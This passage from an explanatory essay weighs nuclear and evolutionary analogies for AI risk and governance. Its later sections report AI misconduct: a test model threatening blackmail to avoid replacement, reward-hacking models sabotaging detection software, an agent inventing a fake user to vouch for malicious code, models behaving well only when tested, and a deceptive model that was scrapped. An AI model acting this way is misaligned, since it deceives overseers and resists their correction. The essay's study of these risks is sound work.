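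Szilard had more success later. He stopped Fermi from publishing a result about graphite, which makes a certain kind of reactor possible, and another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Katja Grace, in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. According to Hatz, Grace thought the campaign probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to.

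Efforts to keep the bomb secret also revealed information about it. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had begun to disappear from journals. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a public report on the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had delivered some 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate, which may have saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

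Ord applies this to a proposal to build more powerful AI first and do the safety work just before it reaches general intelligence. He expects that even a developer with security like that of Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the bomb, would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. The leader would then have almost no time to spare, so safety research has to happen alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, criticize secrecy for a different reason, that it can harm deliberation inside a government and trust between governments.

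Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that it could recruit from communist societies at universities such as Cambridge. But the argument about leaks probably applies more strongly to AI than to the bomb. A stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium and an industry to process it, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Szilard's example is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to delay AI by withholding papers. He had some control over a result while only two or three people knew it, but almost none once the discovery that made it obvious was public.

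### The Manhattan Project and the "arms race"

Admirers of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, see it as showing what a government can do once it commits itself. The American effort began under a badly run committee, which oversaw it for nearly three years. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report with crucial results and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, spending then rose from 15 million dollars in the first three years to 1.8 billion in the next three, and at its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. Only 8 per cent of the money went to scientific work, while most went into industrial plant, above all for separating the kind of uranium that a bomb needs.

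In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because AI companies already build enormous data centres with private money, whereas no company would have paid for an isotope separation plant in 1942. The government's distinctive contribution might be secrecy, but Soviet spies obtained bomb secrets from Los Alamos, which gives little confidence that it could keep an AGI programme secret.

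Critics draw a different lesson from the same project. Fear of a German bomb was a key motive for the American and British programmes, yet Ord notes with some surprise that the two countries did very little spying on German progress. Germany had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. A government can therefore race against a rival that has dropped out. This doesn't prove that any government is doing so now, and the Soviet programme, which worried the Americans less at the time, was real. But it does suggest that governments should find out what a rival is doing before treating its progress as a reason to hurry.

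Politicians and scholars differ over the phrase "arms race". Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject it for AI as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon, though they accept that military uses of AI could set off an arms race. Many prefer "technology race". She describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that combines the fear that drives an arms race with the rewards for finishing first that drive a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Another work in her review compares AI with the space race, in which the superpowers competed largely for prestige.

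The choice of label matters because two countries in an arms race can agree on equal numbers of missiles and still feel safe, but they have no equivalent balance to agree on if both believe that whoever reaches AGI first will win for good. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines rivalry over AGI in these terms. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as a source of danger for the United States.

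### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants led by Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, made important changes to the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes Baruch's version as the first formal American proposal of its kind. Under it, an international authority would take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority's controls were working. The Soviet Union answered within days with its own proposal, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

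Advocates of bold agreements on AI like this episode because the only government with the most powerful weapon in history officially offered to give it up. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 essay, presents it as a parallel to a pause in AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise conclude that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy, and that even people who think mainly in terms of national power may support them. But they add that such support can be fleeting and cynical. By mid-1946, the American administration had already given up whatever hope it had in its own plan.

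Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the think tank RAND, blame the plan's failure on its unfairness. According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. For example, if the United States were ahead when China agreed to freeze the size of AI projects, the United States would stay ahead.

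It is harder to show that unfairness was decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and they expected different things from the talks. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fairer plan would probably have failed as well, and a negotiator can't learn from the episode how much fairness would help. They also stress that it is a single case. They recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and reacted to information along the way, and relying less on how it ended.

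The nuclear negotiators had just fought a catastrophic war on the same side and had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Nobody negotiating about AI has a shared memory of that kind, which could make agreement harder. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other and had interests less directly opposed, which could make it easier.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors

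Control came later, in a more modest form. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and it opened as the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade after Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. As Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, states that had tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament and not to share their weapons, the others promised not to acquire any, and the IAEA would check compliance. In return, members could have peaceful nuclear technology. American defence secretary Robert McNamara had forecast eight new nuclear states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, four more than when the treaty was signed, which is far from perfect but better than many people expected.

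Advocates of an IAEA for AI conclude from this that rivals can cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from spreading while still competing with each other. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", copies the bargain. Participating states would regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that don't join. Another, "NPT+", would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use. Both are open to a common criticism of the NPT, that a group of advanced countries makes rules for everyone else.

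Boudreaux and colleagues explain the timing differently. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement will come before the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean for AI. This account fits the dates better than the idea that the world simply learned from its mistake in 1946. It is also discouraging, because the superpowers took two decades to reach that point and came close to war over Cuba in the meantime.

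The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues in a July paper that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, as the institute says the Soviet Union did. Cheating is a serious worry, and the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. But negotiators wrote inspections into that treaty because they expected cheating. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the treaty banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a device for the inspections that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. The institute's objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that nobody can verify, and whether AI agreements could be verified depends a good deal on the chips used for AI.

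### Chips as uranium

Several proposals compare advanced AI chips to *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium in which a chain reaction can run. An agency would track who holds the chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. The proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make at the highest level, while nobody can inspect the world's algorithms, which exist as text and in people's heads. Chips and fissile material are both scarce, and just as a bomb cannot go off without enough fissile material, a developer cannot train a very large model without enough *compute*, the number of calculations that the chips perform.

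The analogy fails on how much material is enough. The first American uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, according to Ord. Only 0.7 per cent of that, or roughly 70 kilograms, is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Cleverer designs use less, but the same design needs as much today as it did in 1945. In 1939 one physicist put the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, at 44 tons. A year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated a pound or two, but they had corrected a calculation, and the amount physically required had not changed.

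For AI, the compute needed for a given performance falls over time because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 model evaluations between 2012 and 2023 that this requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of almost 3 a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.3 a year down to 1.8. A factor of 6 a year is slightly faster than this range and serves here as a pessimistic case for anyone who wants to control AI through chips.

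If a capability needs *C*₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs *C*₀/*r*ᵗ. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, this gives:

| Years from now | Falling 1.8 times a year | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
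| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The interval understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and the compute needed for a skill such as breaking into computer networks could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for text prediction. Their data also end in 2023 and cover only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that developers have since come to rely on.

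Even the rate in the middle column is a problem for laws with a fixed threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. After two years at a factor of 3, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with a system that falls below the Californian threshold and only just reaches the European one. At a factor of 6, it would fall below both. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but each cut covers more companies and universities, most of which do nothing dangerous.

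Inspectors would have a similar problem. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spend 40 per cent of their capacity on useful work. Two years later, the same result would take about 3,600 of these chips if the computation required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 900 if it fell by a factor of 6, and fewer still if the chips had improved as well. A site with 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but 900 could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. Chips are also not used up, unlike the uranium in a bomb, so a cheat with fewer of them can train for longer.

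Nuclear technology also became more efficient, which weakens the contrast a little. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work, and by Ord's account these separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than other methods. A bomb still needed the same amount of uranium-235, but producing it became much cheaper. If AI efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, a 50-fold gain would take roughly three and a half years.

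Defenders of compute controls reply that new capabilities still need the largest clusters, because the biggest developers can also use efficient methods, and use them to build more capable systems. If so, each dangerous capability would appear first at a site that inspectors can find, and the rest of the world would get it later. This reply seems good, but it changes the purpose of the controls from keeping a capability out of most countries' hands to giving everyone a few years' warning, in which they can repair software or stockpile vaccines. Where no defence exists, the warning is much less useful. The reply also assumes that the leading developer keeps its model weights secure, since a leak would end the delay at once.

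Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, whose work on compute is among the best known, concede that model weights have no direct nuclear counterpart and that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. They mainly borrow the idea of controlling an input. By 1945 the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but this crude form of input control could not work in the long run because lower-grade ore was too common. Advanced chips are easier to control in this respect because they cannot be mined.

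### Other differences, and how much they matter

Nuclear weapons have one purpose, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology already used across the economy. Defenders of the analogy answer that an agreement could cover only the most capable models or certain military uses. They can add that nuclear technology did not come with a clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses either. In Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that diplomats had to negotiate one. But the nuclear industry barely existed then, and a similar boundary for AI would affect thousands of businesses.

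The two technologies also differ in how much strategic value extra capability adds. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country is sure it could strike back after an attack, further warheads add little, so it can accept a limit on its arsenal. They saw no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. This difference weakens the analogy with arms control more than the breadth of AI's uses does, because it removes the reason a limit was tolerable. It would matter less if rivals could reliably sabotage each other's projects, as some strategists propose.

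Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas companies are building AI. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Klyman and Piliero observe that AI development is spread across tens of companies and countries, and conclude that policymakers should focus on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to tightly restrict the technology. Private ownership need not be a great obstacle to oversight in itself, since private companies run nuclear power stations under strict licences. The number of developers matters more. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, a few governments could supervise them all, but as compute requirements fall, more developers become able to build systems that match last year's best.

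Detection is also harder for AI, because a training run releases no fallout. In 1949 American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet bomb test on their filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the difficulty of gauging a rival's progress in AI. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification is among the works that Hatz reviews, thinks the problem could be reduced to a scale that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Inspectors who found a computing cluster would still have to establish what its owner was training on it. Fujimoto and Benz do not think that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings provide evidence that all experts would accept in the way they accept a neutron count.

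Finally, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, while nobody after Hiroshima doubted that atomic bombs destroy cities. Defenders of the analogy can point out that there was considerable doubt before Hiroshima. Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into a giant factory, but five years later he was warning Churchill about the consequences. His change of mind shows that doubts among eminent scientists do not guarantee safety. The example can't be used to estimate how often such warnings come true, since people remember Szilard partly because he was right.

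For these reasons, most of the specialists in Hatz's review do not recommend copying any nuclear institution. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would need something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. Given the figures above, the same capability could meet Vermeer's conditions when it is new and fail them a few years later.

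### The comparison in official use

Leaders of AI companies did much to make the nuclear comparison respectable. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also cited the agency as an example when an interviewer brought up Oppenheimer. Specialists in nuclear policy were less enthusiastic. In a 2023 article for CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, Backovsky and Bryson list several who advised the AI community not to model itself too closely on nuclear governance.

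American officials have since invoked the Manhattan Project more than nuclear inspections. President Trump's November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission, a plan to apply AI to science at the national laboratories, compares the effort's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. In Congress, the nuclear comparison also serves as a warning. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Don Bacon took part in a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that participants often likened AI to nuclear weapons. New START, which had limited American and Russian warheads, expired that same month, so anyone proposing an AI treaty modeled on nuclear arms control now has to explain why it would last longer.

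In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is the closest the two countries have come to a nuclear-style arrangement on AI, though it is much smaller than a treaty. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Like the hotline, an incident channel limits nothing and requires no inspectors, so the falling compute requirement does not weaken it. Fujimoto and Benz would class it as a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness rather than agreed limits.

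The AI talks between the United States and China may be a first step towards the shared understanding that Boudreaux and colleagues consider necessary for anything larger. The two governments do not yet have that understanding. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

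## Direct analogies with evolution and with other species

People who worry about the goals an AI system might develop draw analogies from biology. Arms control is little help with this question because warheads have no goals of their own. Some people compare AI to a more capable species arriving among less capable ones, and others compare training a model to natural selection, which gave humans their appetites.

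Both comparisons treat AI as a new kind of being, a view many researchers reject. *Godfather of AI* (Egan 2026) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on a panel with Geoffrey Hinton in August 2026, objected to "doomerism" and described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people use it badly. On her view the danger comes from the user, whereas an animal can do harm that nobody intended.

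### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are strong, social and fairly clever, but their survival depends mostly on what people do. Most of the people who cleared their forests had nothing against them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, asks whether humans could end up in the same position with superintelligent machines. A Cato Institute review of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* credits him with naming this the "gorilla problem".

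Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the argument without the gorilla analogy. He argues that human intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species. People will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and will then have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

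The argument depends on the premise that greater ability brings control. Hinton thinks examples from nature support this premise, with a baby's control over its mother as a rare exception. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton made the same point in a November 2026 lecture.

One person alone in a forest is no match for a gorilla, and humans had modern-sized brains for a very long time before they became dominant. Their power grew with tools, language and knowledge that built up over generations, so the premise that intelligence gives a species power over others holds better for human societies than for individual brains. This probably makes the comparison more worrying for AI, because a model begins with a large share of what people have ever written down, and its developers can run many copies at once.

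The slogan also needs a more specific definition of "intelligence". Russell himself rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, because a program can plan very well without being able to remember anything. Chess programs can beat every living player, but this skill gives them no control over anything outside the game. The relevant abilities are those that help a system achieve its goals in the world, such as long-range planning, persuasion and hacking, and they matter only if the system has access to something worth controlling.

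The most important difference is that gorillas did not design humans, so they could not influence what humans would want or test an early version. AI developers can do both, at least for now, and Russell's own research depends on it. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. If that works, a machine could be far more capable than its owners and still leave them in charge. The gorilla problem describes well what is at stake if the design fails, but not how likely failure is.

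Russell drew an analogy with another ape, the chimpanzee, in September 2026, when an interviewer asked him what losing control would look like. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he replied that chimpanzees could not say how humans might make them extinct, since they cannot conceive of a nuclear weapon. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a danger is unreal until someone has described it in detail, but it also protects the warning from refutation. It is therefore to Russell's credit that he went on to describe some ways it could happen, including machines provoking a nuclear war by deceiving both sides.

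Russell added that an AI system would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe from which people could recover, because governments would then shut the industry down. A system that reasoned this way would give no small warnings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, an incident Russell also cited according to NDTV, gave an obvious warning, so either they were not planning in the way he fears or they were not yet good at it.

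### The tiger cub

In a 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton offered a tiger cub as the best way to understand the situation with AI emotionally. "We are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub", he said, and such a person should worry unless they can be very sure that the grown tiger won't want to kill them. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* also gives his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI eventually takes control, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

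The premise of the tiger analogy is that a system that is harmless while young can become dangerous as it grows, so good behaviour while it is too weak to hurt anyone is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. This seems right, and it applies equally to children and junior officials.

The owner of a tiger cub knows it will become dangerous because people have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. Hinton therefore needs a separate reason to expect danger from AI, and he gave one in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He argued that an agent that can carry out long tasks must be able to set itself subgoals, just as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining more power and continuing to exist are useful subgoals for almost any goal. Hinton began to call the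 second a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

With that correction, he gave up most of the tiger analogy. A tiger hunts by inherited instinct, which argument can't change. An AI system that infers that power would be useful might also infer that its developers would object, and whether that affects its behavior depends on how they trained it. The subgoal argument therefore has to hold without the analogy. It is plausible for an agent with a lasting goal and few scruples, but much weaker for one that finishes a task and stops.

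Hinton says that his cub "can already blackmail you". He was probably thinking of a test Anthropic reported in May 2025, in which its Claude Opus 4 model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The company and the engineer were fictional, and the testers had deliberately left the model few other options. The test showed that the model could produce blackmail under pressure, but gave little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

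Models also don't grow up as animals do. A developer trains a larger successor and can examine it before release, much as a zoo might breed bigger cats and decide each time whether to open the cage. Hinton replies that the examination may fail. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he calls this problem the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. He also said at the same event, in Tenerife, that getting rid of the tiger is not an option because AI offers too many benefits. If developers can neither give up AI nor rely on examining it, they have to influence the goals it will have when it is more capable.

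### From sugar and sex to training

The evolution argument is meant to show why that might be hard. Natural selection spread whatever genes led their carriers to leave more surviving offspring. It produced appetites that usually led to offspring under the conditions of the time. A taste for sweetness led apes to ripe fruit, and a desire for sex led to babies. Selection did not produce a desire for offspring in the abstract, since no early ape could have understood the idea.

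Then the conditions changed, largely because humans had become clever enough to change them. People now drink sweetened water with no nutrients and have sex with contraception. They know what selection favoured but do not feel obliged to pursue it.

Training a model resembles evolution in one respect. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the model's weights in small steps that improve its score, regardless of which inner drive produces that score. In Cotra's example, the drive to understand chemistry would go with a high score, as sweetness went with nourishment. In new conditions, or once the model is much more capable, that drive can stop leading to high scores.

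Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave this analogy its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call the training process the *base optimiser*. If it produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, that model is a *mesa-optimiser*, and getting its objective to match the one used in training is the problem of *inner alignment*. This problem arises only if training produces a mesa-optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that natural selection also produced plants, which run on built-in responses and don't pursue objectives. Humans are an unusual product of evolution, and the argument assumes that advanced AI will resemble them more than it resembles plants.

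In a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects that at some point a model's abilities will start to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its apparently good motives will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Apes ate because they were hungry, and their descendants did not start eating for the sake of genetic fitness once they could reason about it. Soares argues that a model likewise will not adopt its developers' purposes merely because it can understand them.

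In their popular book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy with evolution and stress how hard its results would have been to foresee. An observer who knew only that selection favoured eating energy-rich food would hardly have predicted sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence to want things at least as odd, and the world that best satisfies those wants to have no place for people.

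Human evolution shows that selection for a result can produce a mind that wants something else. It is much weaker evidence that this usually happens, or that it would end with everyone dead. Humans have not strayed very far from what evolution selected for. There are over eight billion of them, and most want children, although birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world.

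### Why the human case may not carry over

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the argument compares the wrong things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he compares natural selection to the outer process in which researchers choose a model's design, and training to what a brain does during one lifetime. The table shows the two mappings.

| In biology | Counterpart in the evolution argument | Counterpart for Pope |
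|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | The search for good designs and settings |
| The genome | The model's weights | The design and the learning rule |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the model works out while running | Training |
| The move from ancestral to modern life | Using a trained model in new conditions | A fresh training run on different data |

The difference in the last row weakens the analogy most. In the evolution argument, a human who uses contraception is a trained system placed in an unfamiliar environment. Pope objects that today's humans learned from birth in the modern world, not on the savannah. Ancestral and modern people are therefore the results of separate training runs, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

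He explains the sudden rise in human abilities by an oddity of evolution. In most species, he says, what an animal learns dies with it, and only the genome is passed on. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, much of this learning was no longer lost. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, but the ratio is so large that the conclusion would hold even if this assumption were off by a factor of a thousand.

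AI training has no such waste to recover. To repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goal did not include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process received, and let it run without intervening. Pope considers this insane even for someone who cares only about performance. He compares it to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the explosions.

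He does not rule out very fast progress, which might come from AI systems contributing to AI research or gathering new training data for themselves. He finds the second possibility riskier because it could lead a model away from human values. But he expects both to be less abrupt than human history and to allow experiments along the way. He lists eight techniques for controlling models and eleven advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance to clash disastrously. He does not test the pairings but urges others to.

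### What defenders answer

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes the inference that evolution is evidence of nothing because a particular mechanism is absent from AI training. It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the exact mechanism almost never recurs. This objection works against Pope's most sweeping sentence but doesn't challenge his particular explanation, and anyone defending the analogy still has to name a mechanism that evolution and training share.

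A reader commenting under Pope's essay argued that humans made at least two leaps, first when they pulled ahead of other hominins and again when farming societies pulled ahead of other human groups. Culture may explain the first, but people had culture long before they had farms. If leaps keep happening for different reasons, something about intelligence in general may be responsible. Animal culture also complicates Pope's account. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts, and whales pick up one another's songs. Some animals have handed down knowledge for a very long time without a similar leap, so cultural transmission alone can't explain the human ones.

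The two sides are closer on motives than they sound, though not on speed. Even on Pope's mapping, a brain learns from rewards such as sweetness and comes to want things associated with them, like a grandmother's cooking. Few people want the reward signal itself, and many would refuse a drug that supplied it. If training works like that, models will acquire wants that are related to what developers rewarded but not identical to it. This forecast is milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but such wants could still cause problems. The human taste for sugar also poses some difficulty for Pope, because newborns already have it, which makes it a case of an inherited preference meeting a new environment. His best answer is that natural selection could not build the goal of having descendants into a baby's rewards, while developers can choose what they reward and change it partway through training.

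### Coins, keys and wrong goals

Much of this argument no longer has to rely on comparisons with apes, because researchers can train AI systems and observe what they pursue. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles expertly, but they ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end.

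Another of their games is a closer analogy to the sweet tooth. Agents earned points by opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce during training. In the test there were more keys than chests, but the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

These results support the claim that a high score in training doesn't determine what a system will pursue elsewhere. They come from systems trained by gradient descent, so Pope's complaint about mismatched processes doesn't apply to them. But the evidence is modest. An agent that runs right may have only a habit, not a goal. Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels also made the failure much rarer, although the experimenters knew which coincidence to break up, and developers of a large model may not.

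### Narrow training, broad effects

The best-known result for language models was found by accident. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it about other things. On eight open questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave practically no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 per cent. In one control, a model trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class.

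Others soon found that the effect required neither code nor a large model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor et al., 2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports, and found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins et al., 2025), from OpenAI, traces it partly to internal features that correspond to characters, above all a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's behaviour.

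All of these researchers deliberately trained a model on bad examples, which no sensible developer would do. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Working at Anthropic, they started with a model trained on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training, chosen because they were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but the wider misalignment fell by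 75 to 90 per cent.

A small part of training can change a model's behaviour broadly, in ways its developers did not choose, which supports the evolution argument. But the security-class control and the permission to cheat fit that argument badly, because natural selection has no equivalent of explaining to an ape what its appetite is for. The effect seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the character of someone who would behave that way. The resulting characters are also familiar villains from human writing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict wants that no human would recognise. The role-play account of chatbots would have been a better guide to these experiments than the analogy with natural selection.

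None of the experiments tests the sharp left turn. A test would need a model whose abilities suddenly spread to new fields, so that researchers could measure whether its good conduct spread too. The experiments also don't show that a wrong goal would be stable, since in one case a few hundred examples could undo it.

Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from incidents, which have no control group. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. When it encountered the maintainer of the project it was targeting, it invented a second user to vouch for the code, the researcher Paul Christiano said at Hinton's lecture, according to Field. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that later in the year OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed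 that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

Hinton could fairly cite the scrapped model as an example of a tiger cub that grew up badly. Pope could also cite it, because the developer tested the model before releasing it, and natural selection involves no such check. Which argument the case favours depends on how many similarly flawed models pass their tests, and that count would leave out any model that has learned to recognise a test.

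## Direct analogies with electricity, aviation and genetic engineering

People who compare AI with electricity expect a tool that will change the economy enormously over several decades and remain under human control, rather than something with aims of its own, like a tiger cub. Its dangers would resemble those of earlier technologies, so people could borrow safety practices that have worked before. For example, aviation investigators learned from crashes, and scientists in genetic engineering stopped some of their own experiments until they had agreed on precautions.

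### AI as normal technology

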